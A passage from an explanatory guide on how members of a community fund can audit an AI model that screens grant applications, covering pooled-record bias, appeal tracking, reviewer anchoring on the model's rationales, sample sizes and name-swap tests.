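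Applicants to the community fund could pool their letters, scores and applications through someone they trust, who would remove personal details before anyone else saw them. Refused groups will be keener to take part than funded ones, which will distort the figures. In an earlier example, the fund paid for 60 of 100 northern projects and 40 of 100 southern ones. Suppose half of the refused groups share their records, but only a tenth of the funded ones do.

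| | Funded | Refused | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, all applicants | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1.50 |
| South, all applicants | 40 | 60 | 40% | 0.67 |
| North, pooled | 6 | 20 | 23% | 0.30 |
| South, pooled | 4 | 30 | 12% | 0.13 |

The pooled success rates are far too low, but the comparison between north and south is still accurate. The north's odds of funding (groups funded divided by groups refused) are 2.25 times the south's in both halves of the table. The comparison is reliable as long as a group's willingness to take part depends only on its result. If refused southern groups are angrier than refused northern ones and therefore more likely to join, the pooled odds will overstate the bias.

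The pool also has only ten funded groups, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance. The fund could solve both problems by publishing the number of grants and refusals for each side of the city.

### Keeping track of appeals

Appeals take the longest to become useful because members have to wait for them to accumulate. The fund should record the stated reason for each refusal, whether the group appealed, and what the reviewer decided and why.

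Suppose that after a year, 12 of 15 appeals against "no premises" refusals have succeeded, compared with one of 10 appeals against "incomplete budget" refusals. The difference suggests a specific fault, perhaps that the model never receives attachments, where groups put their leases. The fund can then fix the fault and recheck every "no premises" refusal, including those nobody appealed.

The fund should also review a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged, because a low number of appeals doesn't show that there were few mistakes. A convincing letter may persuade a group not to appeal a mistaken refusal, just as the rationales at MIT Solve persuaded screeners to follow bad advice.

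Reviewers are open to the same influence, so they should score the application themselves before they see the model's score or its reasons. Otherwise they may mainly judge whether the letter is well written. This requires more of their time from the fund, but a reviewer who starts from the letter may miss the cases the appeal process is meant to catch.

### What remains out of reach

Members who can't submit altered applications are like an auditor who sees only outputs. They can't find out how a lease would have affected the library's score, or whether a second run would have given it a 5. They also can't learn from past cases why southern groups do worse.

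A small fund may also never have enough cases. Members would need about 97 applications from each side of the city to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% versus 40%. A fund that receives 20 applications a year would take almost ten years to collect that many, and would probably have replaced its model several times by then.

Some groups have no series of cases to examine. A housing cooperative, for example, may choose a roofing contractor once in twenty years. Its members can call the contractor to confirm the price and the guarantee, and read their own rules on conflicts of interest. If they can query the system, they can also swap only the two firms' names in the bids and see whether it recommends the same bid or the same name.
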